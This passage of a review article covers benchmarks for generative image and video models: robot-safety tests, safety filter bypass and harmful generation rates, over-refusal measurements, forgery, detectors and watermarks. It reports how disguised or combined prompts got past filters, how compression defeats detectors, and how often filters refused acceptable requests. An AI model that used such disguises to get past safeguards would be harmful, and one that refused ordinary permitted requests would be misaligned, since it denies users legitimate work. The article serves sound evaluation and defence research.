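| Video model | Task completed: ordinary | Task completed: infeasible | Task completed: unsafe | Plausible contact: ordinary | Plausible contact: unsafe |
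|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kling-v2.6 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Cosmos-2B | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Wan2.2 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Cosmos-14B | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Veo-3.1-Fast | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| LingBot-World | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

Google's Veo completed infeasible and unsafe tasks almost as often as ordinary ones. When prompted to move a white cup that was not in the picture, both Kling and Cosmos-14B generated one. The open models had lower completion scores, but they also had trouble with ordinary tasks, so the capability confound applies here too and the lower scores are not evidence of caution.

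Li and colleagues also had people rate how well a model suppressed the danger in an unsafe instruction, from 1 (not at all) to 5, and they report the results for Kling and Veo. For instructions to damage the surroundings, Kling averaged 1.3, with nine of its ten clips rated 1, and Veo averaged 2.3. For instructions to attack people, Kling averaged 2.0 and Veo averaged 2.6. Each average is based on only ten clips, but neither model reliably suppressed the danger.

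The clearest case is an instruction to attack a person with a racket. Cosmos-14B generated an arm that gripped the racket improperly, and the racket buckled. Kling generated a firm grip and a coherent swing at the person. Kling's clip would score higher on a plausibility test, but it would be much more dangerous for a robot to imitate. Hitting someone with a racket is physically possible, so improving the physics cannot remove this kind of risk.

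The ratings for contact between arm and object fit this. All seven models scored at least slightly higher on unsafe instructions than on ordinary ones, so harmful instructions did not make the contact look less real. This does not show that the models generate violence better, because the comparison uses only 20 unsafe and 10 ordinary clips per model, and five of the seven did worse on unsafe instructions when rated on how objects then interacted with their surroundings.

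Li and colleagues also used judge models to cover the full set of tests. GPT-5.4 agreed fairly well with people on task completion and safety but less well on physical detail, where it was too lenient. In this kind of evaluation, a judge model may be more useful for spotting dangerous actions than for checking physics.

RoboTrustBench covers only part of physical safety. Its ratings record whether a model toned down a harmful instruction, but not how likely or serious an injury would be. Nobody ran the actions on a robot, which was a sensible precaution but leaves open how often a bad clip would make a robot move unsafely. Evaluating videos that people might copy, such as the training film with workers sheltering under a cracked span, requires other prompts and raters who know the job.

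### Rendering physics and predicting it

A model that renders physics well generates clips of events that could happen, but it may not predict what will happen given the state of a real scene. For example, a clip in which a cracked bridge stands and a clip in which the same bridge falls can be equally plausible. An engineer needs to know which outcome is right, and plausibility scores do not measure that.

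PhyMetric's prompts often state the outcome. One caption describes a rubber duck floating at the surface after being placed in water, and another describes an ice cube melting into a small puddle on a warm plate. A model can do well by drawing what the caption describes, without working out whether a duck floats. Meng and colleagues explicitly take no position on whether a model that does well on their benchmark has any deeper understanding of physics.

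The image-to-video half of PVBench comes closer to prediction, since the model has to continue from a given picture. But most of its scores measure whether a clip follows physical laws, without a record of what really happened next for comparison. Chen and colleagues plan to create such reference outcomes with physics simulators. So far, giving models the first frame has not reliably helped. Its effect on scores for mechanics and conservation ranged from a loss of 5.2 points for MiniMax H3 to a gain of 4.3 for LingBot-Video.

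A proper test of prediction would hide the outcome and compare the model's answer with what happened. Chen and colleagues describe Physics-IQ, a benchmark that has models continue footage of real scenes and measures how much the areas of motion overlap with those in the real continuation. Overlap is only a stand-in for physical quantities such as speed or force, but the benchmark does compare the model's output with a real outcome. Meng and colleagues mention LikePhys, which checks whether a model treats a physically valid video as more likely than an invalid one. This is a more direct test of what the model has learned, but it still doesn't test forecasting.

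A forecast also has to be repeatable or come with accurate probabilities. Video models start from random noise, so the same prompt can produce different clips. If the cracked bridge stands in six clips out of ten, that 60% is a useful estimate only if someone has checked such percentages against real bridges. PhyMetric uses one clip per scene and PVBench uses one fixed random seed, so neither shows how much the outcome would vary.

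The tests with infeasible instructions in RoboTrustBench are the best evidence here against trusting these models as predictors. The correct forecast in those tests is that the robot will fail, but Kling mostly showed it succeeding. If a robot used such clips to choose between plans, nearly every plan would appear to work. However, the models were prompted to depict a task, not to predict what would happen if the robot tried it. Li and colleagues have not yet tested whether their scores track the success of real robots.

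## How is security measured?

Evaluators measure security by sending a system requests for prohibited content, then counting how many it blocks and how many lead to harmful output. Either count can mislead, because a model may accept a prohibited request and still produce nothing harmful. A safeguard may have changed the result, or the model may have been unable to draw what the user asked for. To tell these cases apart, evaluators need more than one number, and they usually need to test some acceptable requests too.

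### The steps of a test

A test starts with a list of prohibited content. Miao and colleagues based theirs on the usage policies of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic and on a survey of dozens of safety practitioners. The conference version of their benchmark, *T2VSafetyBench*, covers 14 aspects, including gore, discrimination, trademarks and misuse of public figures. Three concern temporal risk, where every frame is harmless but the sequence is not, for example when a billboard shows an obscene word in two halves. The list determines what counts as a failure, so a model can fail for producing grotesque horror, which a provider serving film-makers might allow.

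Miao and colleagues assembled 5,151 prompts for their evaluation. They drew 2,841 from existing collections of prompts and images, had GPT-4 write 1,558, and produced 752 adversarial ones with automated attack methods.

A system can check for unsafe content at several stages, and refusals can look different from one system to another. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes a language model that checks each request before it reaches the image generator. A monitor then examines the prompt and any uploaded pictures, and later the finished picture. In *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) treated error messages from some image generators as refusals, but FLUX1.1-Pro returned a black picture instead. A script that only checked whether a file had arrived would count the black picture as a successful attack.

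Next, a judge model or a person decides whether the output is harmful. Potter and colleagues gave their judge model ten evenly spaced frames from each video, enough to recognise a weapon but not to measure how fast a light flashes. The judge's agreement with people ranged from 96% on nudity to 72% on violence and weapons. Disagreements can be much larger for a single video model. In T2VSafetyBench, GPT-4o marked 86% of Kling's videos in the trademark category as unsafe, while human raters marked 38%.

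The last step is to compute the bypass rate, the share of requests that get through, and the harmful generation rate, the share that end in harmful output. In *VMDT*, Potter and colleagues divide both by the total number of prohibited requests, so refused requests count as causing no harm in the harmful generation rate. Dividing by the number of videos generated would exclude refusals and give a different figure.

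The bypass rate and the harmful generation rate can differ widely. OpenAI tested GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the models behind ChatGPT Images 2.5, on prompts designed to produce prohibited pictures. The system returned a safe picture for 77.0% of the prompts, blocked 21.9% and showed an unsafe picture for 1.09%. The bypass rate was therefore about 78%, and the harmful generation rate was about 1%. The safe pictures may have appeared because the model deliberately drew harmless versions, because some prompts were less dangerous than intended, or because the model failed to draw what they described. The published figures aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

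### The capability confound in numbers

When a model produces few harmful videos, the cause matters. In a hypothetical test, an evaluator sends the same 100 prohibited requests to two video models. Model X refuses 60 and produces 30 harmful videos. Model Y refuses none but produces only 25, because most of its videos are too garbled to show anything.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Requests refused | 60 | 0 |
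| Harmful videos | 30 | 25 |
| Other videos | 10 | 75 |
| Bypass rate | 40% | 100% |
| Harmful generation rate | 30% | 25% |
| Harmful share of videos generated | 75% | 25% |

Y produced fewer harmful videos than X, but its lower rate is not evidence of a safeguard, because Y has none. If Y's developer improved the model until it rendered accepted requests as well as X does, Y's harmful generation rate would rise to 75%, while X's would stay at 30%. Users of Y can also keep retrying a failed request, because Y never refuses.

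The bypass rate alone is not enough to measure security, because a model can have safeguards other than refusal. Miao and colleagues found that the video generator Pika accepted requests for trademarked logos but usually left the logos out, a behavior they think it learned in training. Its bypass rate on those requests would make it look unprotected.

A better check adds harmless requests of similar difficulty, as Leng and colleagues did when they counted damaged pictures. If Y also fails on 75 of 100 harmless requests, it is a weak generator. If it renders 90 of them well, something is suppressing the harmful content.

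### When weaker generators look safer

T2VSafetyBench provided early evidence of this problem in real video models. Miao and colleagues ran 689 of their prompts through nine generators, making one video per prompt. GPT-4o and 60 volunteers judged the videos, with at least three volunteers rating each one.

Human raters judged 61.9% of Open-Sora's outputs unsafe, the highest share, and 18.9% of Open-Sora-Plan's, the lowest. The other seven models ranged from 27.2% for Kling to 51.2% for Pika. Open-Sora and Open-Sora-Plan ranked at opposite ends even though, according to Miao and colleagues, neither could detect sexual content.

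Miao and colleagues attribute much of Open-Sora-Plan's low score to weak video generation. Many of its public figures were unrecognisable, and none of its trademark videos counted as unsafe because it could not render trademarks clearly enough. It also missed subtle sexual suggestion in some prompts. They warn that all nine models scored low on discrimination mostly because something so abstract is hard to depict.

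The researchers extend this argument to temporal risk, saying that Pika, Ying and Vidu scored worse than other commercial models because they were better at showing continuous action and change. The human ratings only partly support this. For harmful sequences of actions, raters judged 40.0% of Pika's videos unsafe, slightly below the 41.8% for Gen3, another commercial model. The study did not measure capability separately, so the explanation rests on the researchers' reading of the videos. It also reported only the unsafe share, without a bypass rate, which makes it hard to tell how much refusals contributed to a low score.

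VMDT provides the missing rate, from Potter and colleagues' tests of seven video generators on 780 prompts in 13 risk categories. Half of the test uses direct requests, and the other half uses versions disguised to look innocent. The last column of the table comes from a separate VMDT test of how accurately generated videos match difficult prompts.

| Video generator | Bypass rate: direct | Harmful generation rate: direct | Bypass rate: disguised | Harmful generation rate: disguised | Accuracy on difficult prompts |
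|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoCrafter2 | 100% | 34% | 100% | 14% | 35.7% |
| CogVideoX-5B | 100% | 45% | 100% | 26% | 37.8% |
| OpenSora 1.2 | 100% | 46% | 100% | 21% | 37.1% |
| Vchitect-2.0 | 100% | 46% | 100% | 19% | 49.0% |
| Pika | 95% | 52% | 100% | 28% | 63.0% |
| Luma | 58% | 19% | 92% | 14% | 67.6% |
| Nova Reel | 19% | 8% | 54% | 11% | 45.9% |

The four open models refused none of the requests. Disguising the requests raised the bypass rate of all three commercial models, but six of the seven models then produced less harmful content. Potter and colleagues attribute the decrease to limited capability, since the disguised prompts describe more complicated scenes that the models struggle to render.

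Nova Reel's harmful generation rate rose from 8% to 11%, although the paper describes the fall in this rate as consistent. The share of accepted requests that ended in harmful video roughly halved, from 42% to 20%, but almost three times as many requests were accepted.

The capability explanation is plausible but not proven. Potter and colleagues told the judge model to flag only direct and explicit harm, so it might not have flagged a faithful rendering of a softened request. The accuracy column gives the explanation some support. Among the five models that blocked almost nothing, Pika was the most accurate and had the highest harmful generation rates, while VideoCrafter2 was narrowly the least accurate and had the lowest. But Vchitect-2.0 doesn't fit this pattern, because it was more accurate than CogVideoX-5B yet produced less harmful content from disguised requests.

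The safeguards that existed were uneven. Luma and Nova Reel blocked more requests for child sexual abuse material and pornography, but their bypass rates stayed high for physical harm and temporal risk. An appendix to the paper calls Luma the safest model overall, but in its own table Nova Reel averaged lower on both rates.

### Harmless inputs, harmful output

Many generators now accept pictures as well as text. Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a real bridge and asks the model to make it collapse. The two inputs together can produce a fake news report, but a filter that checks only one of them could miss the risk, because the photograph shows an ordinary bridge and the text would suit a disaster film.

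*UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested such combinations on 15 unified models, using 6,802 cases across seven kinds of task. For image output, the researchers described a harmful target picture and then wrote four tasks that would lead to it: creating the picture from text, editing an existing image, combining two images, and making a series of edits over several turns. Because the target stays the same, differences in results should come mainly from the form of the request. The researchers designed the individual inputs to seem harmless but become unsafe in combination.

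Three judge models scored severity, and their average scores correlated at 0.96 with human ratings. The table shows what the paper calls the attack success rate for four of the tested models.

| Model | Text to image | Editing one image | Combining images | Several turns of editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.4% | 29.0% | 34.8% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 44.0% | 51.6% | 43.5% | 53.9% |
| UniWorld-V1 | 59.6% | 45.5% | 28.5% | 36.0% |
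| OmniGen2 | 55.8% | 44.9% | 26.1% | 17.4% |

GPT-5 was most vulnerable when combining images. Gemini 2.5 was most vulnerable when editing them, especially over several turns, although the paper's general conclusion is that combining images raises the risk. GPT-5 did much better when the output was text, with rates between 5.5% and 12.7%, so a good safety score for a model's text is little evidence that its images are safe.

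By contrast, every open model that supported editing or combining images had a lower rate on those tasks than on text-to-image generation. Lee and colleagues note that open models generate output however unsafe the request, so refusals do not explain the drop. The models probably struggled with the more complicated tasks, which would be the capability confound, but confirming that would require testing them on harmless versions of the same tasks.

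These figures should not be compared directly with VMDT's harmful generation rates. Lee and colleagues define the attack success rate as the share of generated outputs that are harmful. Read literally, this definition excludes refused requests from the denominator.

Their claim that better models are riskier also needs caution. They report a correlation of 0.53 between harmful image output and scores on GenEval, a test of image generation. However, the figures they print for four models give a correlation of about −0.3. Using only the text-to-image rates gives the reported 0.53. Four models are too few to establish whether better models are riskier.

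*SafeGen-Bench* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to video. It has 392 pairs of a starting picture and a text prompt, in ten categories. One example pairs a picture of two presidential candidates with a prompt for them to hug, which creates a record of a meeting that never happened.

GPT-4o gave each video an unsafety score. The averages for the five models ranged from 17.1 for Runway's Gen-3 Turbo to 44.5 for CogVideoX. These scores measure severity, not the percentage of videos that were harmful.

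Gen-3 Turbo also had the lowest quality score, 46.9, while CogVideoX had the highest, 66.8. Ma and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between safety and quality, and they show that Gen-3 Turbo performed poorly even on a harmless request for a woman dancing. But the model also had a filter that rejected some requests, so its low unsafety score probably reflects both the filter and its limited ability to generate what was requested. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores do not describe current products.

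The researchers then tried separate filters for text and starting pictures. They report an 80% failure rate across seven of the ten categories. The text filter caught 35% of the self-harm prompts and none of the misinformation prompts. Not all of these failures came from combining harmless inputs. One prompt told the model to show hands picking up a knife "to stab themselves", which a text filter should catch without seeing the picture.

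Evading a filter did not always lead to more unsafe videos. When Ma and colleagues altered the self-harm prompts in two ways to evade safeguards, the text filter caught only 9% or 13% of them, depending on the method. But CogVideoX's unsafety score fell from 70.8 to 32.0 or 40.5, apparently because the model understood the altered prompts less well. VMDT's disguised requests also got past the filter but made the task harder for the generator.

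### Refusing acceptable requests

To measure over-refusal, evaluators need acceptable requests, preferably ones that resemble prohibited requests so closely that a crude filter would mistakenly block them. A test containing only prohibited requests cannot reveal over-refusal, because refusal is always the right answer.

Cheng and colleagues built a set of 4,600 such prompts for image generators, along with 1,785 harmful ones. One acceptable prompt is for an illustrated tutorial on using fireworks to destroy infrastructure in the video game Minecraft. FLUX1.1-Pro and DALL·E 3 refused it, while Imagen 3 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 made the picture.

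The researchers tested five systems on 1,800 of the acceptable prompts. In the individual privacy category, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large refused none. DALL·E 3 refused 88% through ChatGPT but only 7.5% of the same prompts through OpenAI's developer interface, so over-refusal depends on the whole product and not just the model.

Systems that responded more safely to harmful prompts also tended to refuse acceptable ones more often, with a rank correlation of 0.898. The safety measure counts both refusals and harmless pictures as safe, so the capability confound can affect it too. The refusal rates are also a poor guide to everyday use, because Cheng and colleagues kept only prompts that another model, Chameleon-7B, often refused.

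For video, OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) reports both kinds of error. OpenAI made test videos with a "helpful-only" version of the model, which does not refuse requests, and ran its filters on them. Depending on the category, the filters caught from 95.1% (violence and gore) to 99.7% (self-harm) of unsafe content, and wrongly blocked from 0.9% (extremism and hate) to 5.4% (self-harm) of acceptable content. This method largely avoids the capability confound because the filters are tested on unsafe videos that already exist. However, OpenAI was testing its own product, and the share of unsafe videos caught does not measure how often requests bypass the safeguards.

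Even a low rate of false blocks can affect many users when most requests are acceptable. Suppose 100 of 10,000 videos break the rules on violence. At the rates OpenAI reports for that category, the filters would block 95 of those 100 videos and wrongly block 297 of the 9,900 acceptable ones. About three in four blocks would then be mistakes. The true proportion may well be lower, since everyday videos are probably easier to classify than those in OpenAI's test. OpenAI gives no over-refusal rate for ChatGPT Images 2.5, so users cannot tell how many acceptable pictures its filters block.

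## How is forgery risk measured?

A forged newspaper page can pass a filter for violence or nudity because its only fault is a false claim. Evaluators therefore need separate tests for forgery risk. They can measure whether a generator will make a credible forgery, whether a detector can recognise it, and whether a watermark or provenance record survives to identify it. A model may do well on one of these tests and badly on another. For example, it may illustrate any false claim but put a robust watermark on every image. Another model may refuse most requests, yet produce undetectable images when it does comply.

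### Will the generator make a credible forgery?

*False Claims, Credible Images* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents EpiReal-Bench, which tests whether commercial image generators will illustrate false claims about the real world. The researchers collected 1,586 candidate claims, most of them written by a language model, about real people, places, organisations and events. Five annotators removed any that were ambiguous, implausible or not clearly false. The final set has 1,000 claims, 100 in each of ten fields such as elections, health and disasters.

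Ye and colleagues combined each claim with ten formats that people tend to trust, including newspaper pages, phone alerts and documentary photographs. They sent the resulting 10,000 prompts to four generators, without trying to disguise the requests. A judge model, GPT-5.4, scored each picture from 1 to 5 on how fully it conveyed the claim, and only a 5 counted as a success. In a separate test, they asked each model whether the claims were false.

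| Generator | Claims recognised as false when asked | Success rate: all formats | Success rate: newspaper pages | Success rate: documentary photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 (OpenAI) | 100% | 77.0% | 92.3% | 23.9% |
| Nano Banana 2 (Google) | 100% | 55.8% | 32.5% | 17.5% |
| Grok Imagen 2.0 (xAI) | 58.4% | 89.4% | 94.0% | 74.6% |
| Seedream 5.0 Flash (ByteDance) | 45.9% | 73.2% | 63.6% | 23.0% |

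GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana 2 recognised every claim as false but still illustrated most of them, so a failure to recognise false claims does not explain their results, though it may partly explain those of the other two models. Ye and colleagues also had each model check the claim before illustrating it. With this step, 93% of attempts on Nano Banana 2 failed to reach a score of 5, compared with only 36% on Grok Imagen 2.0. Pictures that scored 4 counted among these failures, so the step did not necessarily prevent a usable forgery.

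All four generators had their lowest success rate on documentary photographs. Ye and colleagues attribute this to stronger safeguards for that format, but the scoring rule may be part of the reason. A newspaper page can carry a false claim in its headline, whereas a photograph has to convey it with few or no words, which is hard for a claim about unemployment figures. GPT-Image-2's photographs still averaged 3.99 out of 5, which suggests that many of them conveyed most of the claim. This resembles the capability confound, except that the limitation lies in the format.

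A picture can convey a claim fully and still look fake, so Ye and colleagues scored visual credibility separately, also from 1 to 5, based on coherence, lettering, layout and visible flaws. GPT-Image-2's pictures averaged about 4.1 across seven judge models. Twenty people rated a sample of 1,000 pictures, and their scores varied between formats much as the judge models' scores did. The sample contained only generated pictures, so it is unknown how a genuine newspaper page would have scored. A person can also rate a picture as authentic-looking without being deceived by it, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not measure effects on belief.

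Every claim in the benchmark is false, so the success rate cannot measure over-refusal. Testing for over-refusal would require true claims and openly fictional ones in the same layouts, such as a newspaper page made as a film prop.

### Reading a detector's score

A detector flags an image as generated if its score is above a threshold that the user or developer sets. Lowering the threshold raises recall, which detection papers often call the true positive rate, but usually raises the false positive rate too.

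Suppose a detector gives three generated images scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three authentic images scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, it catches two of the three generated images and wrongly flags one of the three authentic ones. With a threshold of 0.35, it catches all three generated images and still has one false alarm. With a threshold of 0.75, it catches two and has no false alarms.

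The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen generated image scores higher than a randomly chosen authentic one. In the example, the generated image scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of one generated and one authentic image, so the area is 8/9, or about 0.89. Perfect separation would give 1, and random scores would give 0.5 on average.

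The area under the ROC curve is useful for comparing detectors because it does not depend on a threshold. But a newsroom has to choose a threshold, and it also needs to know how often a flagged image is actually generated. As with the blocks made by Sora 2's filters, that depends on the base rate, which here is the share of checked images that are generated. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images are generated, and a detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the authentic ones. It would flag 590 images, of which only 95, or about 16%, would be generated.

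| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Authentic | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the detector's 590 alarms, about 16%, are correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to just under 1%. Overall accuracy is not a useful measure here, because a detector that never flagged anything would classify 99% of the images correctly, compared with 95% for this one.

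If half of the 10,000 images were generated, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. Benchmarks usually contain equal numbers of generated and authentic images, so their results are a poor guide to how reliable an alarm would be on a platform where most images are authentic. A fact-checker who tests only images that already look suspicious may see a mix closer to the benchmark's. Even where only 1% of images are generated, an alarm raises the probability that an image is generated to 16%, which justifies a closer look but not a label saying "fake".

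### Detectors on unfamiliar images

Detector developers often report accuracy above 95%. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, AIGIBench, to test how well such results hold up. They retrained 11 detectors on the same 144,000 images, made with two older generators, ProGAN and Stable Diffusion 1.4. They then tested the detectors on 25 image sets: 23 from individual generation methods, including face-swapping tools, and two from social media and AI art sites.

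The table shows results for four of the detectors. The first three columns of figures are averages over all 25 sets. For the third column, the researchers compressed every image as a JPEG at a quality setting of 50.

| Detector | Authentic images wrongly flagged | Generated images caught | Generated images caught after compression | Generated images from social media caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
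| SAFE | 3.2% | 63.0% | 0.0% | 16.4% |
| AIDE | 11.9% | 67.0% | 1.5% | 18.4% |
| LaDeDa | 8.3% | 54.9% | 0.0% | 19.4% |
| CLIPDetection | 26.7% | 71.5% | 33.0% | 55.5% |

SAFE had the highest average accuracy, 79.9%, but that figure combines a low false positive rate with a mediocre true positive rate. At the base rate in the example above, it would raise about 380 alarms, 63 of them correct. CLIPDetection caught far more of the fake social media images but also wrongly flagged 47% of the authentic images in that set.

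After compression at quality 50, SAFE classified every image as authentic. A different threshold would not have helped, because its average precision, another measure that does not depend on a single threshold, fell from 82.6% to 48.7%, about what random scores would give on a balanced set. Quality 50 is fairly heavy compression, but the test shows that an ordinary file operation can remove the traces a detector relies on.

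AIGIBench trains the detectors once, but in practice developers retrain them as new generators appear. *AI-GenBench* (Pellegrini, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2025) simulates that process. It orders 36 generators from 2017 to 2024 by release date and divides them into nine groups of four. It trains a detector on the oldest group and tests it on the next, then trains it on that group as well and tests it on the third, and so on. It also compresses, blurs, resizes and crops the test images to imitate what happens to pictures online.

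Detector performance declined unevenly. The largest drop came when detectors trained on generators released up to June 2022 were first tested on DeepFloyd IF and three versions of Stable Diffusion. A smaller drop came when detectors trained on generators released up to November 2021 were tested on the next group, which contained early diffusion-based models. Pellegrini and colleagues conclude that performance suffers most when the way generators work changes substantially, and that it recovers once detectors are trained on the new kind of image.

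A detector built on the vision model DINOv2 had the highest area under the ROC curve, 0.94, averaged over all the tests on unseen generators, but its accuracy was only 84%. This can happen when a detector usually gives generated images higher scores than authentic ones but its threshold is in the wrong place. A detector built on the vision model CLIP had a lower area, 0.92, but slightly higher accuracy, 85%, so the choice of metric changed which detector ranked first.

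Detectors did much worse on the newest of these benchmarks, *AIGI-26* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It tested 15 detectors, as their developers released them, on images from 26 generators dating from 2025 and 2026. Their accuracy ranged from 38.8% to 55.4%, where guessing would give 50%. SAFE, the most accurate detector in AIGIBench, caught 0.2% of the generated images.

The age of the detectors may not be the only cause of their failure. Ding and colleagues sensibly saved every image as a JPEG so that detectors could not rely on differences in file format. But AIGIBench had already shown that compression alone can make SAFE fail. The experiment therefore does not show how much of the failure came from new generators and how much from compression.

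Retraining greatly improved accuracy. After training on 5% of the AIGI-26 images, the researchers' own detector, MAFDNet, classified 88.5% of the rest correctly, and two older detectors reached 87.1%. But the training images came from the same 26 generators as the test images. On two other recent collections, DailyBench and Treasure-37, MAFDNet's accuracy fell to 69.8% and 68.3%.

Evidence from images that people actually shared also suggests that detectors catch a smaller share of generated images over time. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) tested three specialised detectors and three general-purpose AI models on 10,866 generated images from 2023 to 2025, taken from a misinformation dataset, and on authentic images from the same years. The true positive rate fell consistently, while the false positive rate stayed fairly stable. Newer generators are the likelier explanation, because if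 changes in how platforms process images were the main cause, the scores for authentic images would probably have shifted too.

Images from recent generators can still be detected. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) tests a new detector, FOX, on images from 33 generators. Its average area under the ROC curve was 0.96 overall and 0.93 on the 14 generators released after December 2024, which included GPT-Image-2 and Veo 3. Four older methods retrained on the same data scored 0.83 to 0.89 on those 14. These figures come from FOX's developers, and, as the DINOv2 result shows, a high area does not guarantee high accuracy at a fixed threshold.

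### Why a score belongs to a pair

A detection score depends on both the detector and the generator. In AIGIBench, SAFE caught 99.8% of the images from FLUX.1-dev but only 1.8% of those from DALL·E 3. CLIPDetection caught 75.2% of the DALL·E 3 images, so SAFE's low score does not show that they are nearly undetectable. However, CLIPDetection also wrongly flagged about a quarter of the authentic images in the same set. On FLUX.1-dev, SAFE did better than CLIPDetection.

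The score becomes outdated when either the generator or the detector changes. A new version of the generator may produce output without the traces that the detector learned to recognise. Retraining the detector can also make the same generator's output easier to detect, as it did when Leng and colleagues retrained DE-FAKE.

How often a detector flags authentic images also matters. A detector called LTD, retrained on AIGI-26, caught 94% of the generated images in DailyBench but also flagged 90% of the authentic ones, so its threshold was useless for that collection. A detection result is therefore hard to interpret without the versions of the generator and the detector, the threshold, the source of the authentic images, the processing applied to the files and the date of the test.

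For a joint assessment, evaluators should run the same detectors on all the generators at about the same time, because a difference between last year's score and this year's may be due only to retraining. The benchmarks described here consist of still images, so their scores are weak evidence of how well detectors recognise generated video, where motion can provide further clues.

### Does the watermark survive?

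Some providers add watermarks by choice and others because the law requires it. A matching program is later used to try to read the signal. Many watermarks carry a string of bits, which might identify the provider or the model. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes measures of robustness, payload and visible distortion for watermarks in generated video.

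To measure robustness, an evaluator embeds a known string of bits, alters the file, for instance by compressing or cropping it, and reads the bits back. Robustness is one minus the share of bits that come back wrong:

*R* = 1 − *d*/*L*

Here *L* is the number of embedded bits and *d* is the number that are wrong. If 4 of 64 bits are wrong, robustness is 1 − 4/64 = 0.9375. A destroyed watermark scores about 0.5, not zero, because random guesses get about half the bits right.

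Whether 0.9375 is good enough depends on the purpose. To detect a particular 64-bit mark, 60 matching bits are enough. If an unmarked file yields random bits, the chance that 60 or more of them match is about 1 in 27 trillion. But if the bits encode a serial number for one model among millions, four wrong bits could give the wrong number unless the code includes extra bits for correcting errors.

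An average over many files can also mislead. A robustness of 0.9375 could mean that every file has four wrong bits, and a reader that tolerates a few errors would still recognise them all. It could also mean that seven files in eight have no wrong bits and the eighth has lost its watermark altogether. Evaluators can avoid this ambiguity by reporting the share of files that the reader still recognises after each kind of alteration, and how often it finds a watermark in unmarked files.

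Payload is the number of bits in the watermark, 64 in this example. A larger payload can identify more models or users, but each bit tends to be harder to recover if the file and the watermark's visibility stay the same. To measure visibility, the evaluator generates a video with and without the watermark, using the same prompt and random seed, and calculates how different the frames would look to a viewer. A stronger signal is usually easier to recover but more visible, so a robustness score means little without the payload and visibility.

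Few developers of generators report such tests. Zhang and colleagues examined six representative image and video generation projects and found that only one had evaluated provenance. *SynthID-Image* (2025), the paper on that project, describes the image version of SynthID, the Google watermark that a tool found in the Howrah bus station video. The paper covers alterations such as colour changes, but the developer ran the tests itself. An independent test would let outsiders choose the alterations, include files that have passed through real social media platforms, and publish failures as well as successes. The Howrah video shows that SynthID can survive in a shared clip, but one success is not enough to estimate how often it does.

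### Does the provenance record survive?

A provenance record is usually attached to the image file, while a watermark is part of the picture itself. The most widely used standard for these records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA. Software can check whether a C2PA record is intact, its digital signature is genuine, and the signer is on a list of trusted parties.

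Any operation that copies the picture without its attached data loses the provenance record. A screenshot does this because it creates a new file from what is on the screen. A platform can do it by re-encoding an upload and saving only the image, and a forger can do it on purpose with ordinary software. It also happens in routine data preparation. When Ding and colleagues prepared AIGI-26, they saved all 253,200 images as JPEGs without the attached data, which would have deleted any provenance records stored there. A record that survives becomes invalid if someone edits the picture without updating the record, because the signed description no longer matches the contents.

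Zhang and colleagues define the validation rate as the share of generated files whose record passes the check. A file with no record counts as zero, the same as a file whose record fails. If a provider attaches records to 100 images, uploads them to a platform, and 60 records pass afterwards, the validation rate is 60%, whether the platform deleted the other 40 records or damaged them. But a failed check warns the viewer that something has changed, while a missing record gives no warning. Evaluators should therefore count missing and failed records separately, and repeat the count after each step a file is likely to go through.

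Many authentic photographs have never had a provenance record, so a missing one does not make a picture suspicious. A valid record can show who signed the file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that a caption describes the picture truthfully. A watermark can survive a screenshot that removes the record, which is why some providers use both. To measure the protection from using both, evaluators need to apply the same alterations to the same files and count how many lose the watermark, how many lose the record, and how many lose both.

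## When does improving one dimension worsen another?

Correcting the way debris falls in generated videos may remove the flaw that would have exposed one of them as a fake. A stricter filter may block film-makers as well as forgers. The support for trade-offs like these ranges from a mathematical proof to a reasonable guess.

### The Pareto front

A model or setting is on the Pareto front if no available alternative is better on one dimension and at least as good on all the others. Moving from one point on the front to another always makes at least one dimension worse. If a model is not on the front, switching to an available alternative can improve one dimension without worsening the rest.

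In the supplement to *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection*, Ma, Xue and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment that happens to illustrate this. They used EasyAnimate, an open video model, and varied its guidance scale, which controls how strongly the prompt steers each step of generation. At each of seven values, they made 200 videos, mixed them with 200 authentic ones and ran a range of detectors on each set.

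The table shows results for UnivFD, a detector that classifies single frames, after training on videos from the generator Open-Sora. The quality score comes from VBench, the predecessor of VBench-2.0, and combines the look of the frames with the consistency and motion of the video. In the last column, the two goals are high quality and high detectability.

| Guidance scale | Quality score | Area under the ROC curve | On the Pareto front? |
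|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 76.28 | 0.643 | No |
| 2.0 | 78.97 | 0.741 | No |
| 4.0 | 79.70 | 0.835 | Yes |
| 6.0 | 79.03 | 0.867 | Yes |
| 8.0 | 78.96 | 0.893 | Yes |
| 10.0 | 78.60 | 0.888 | No |
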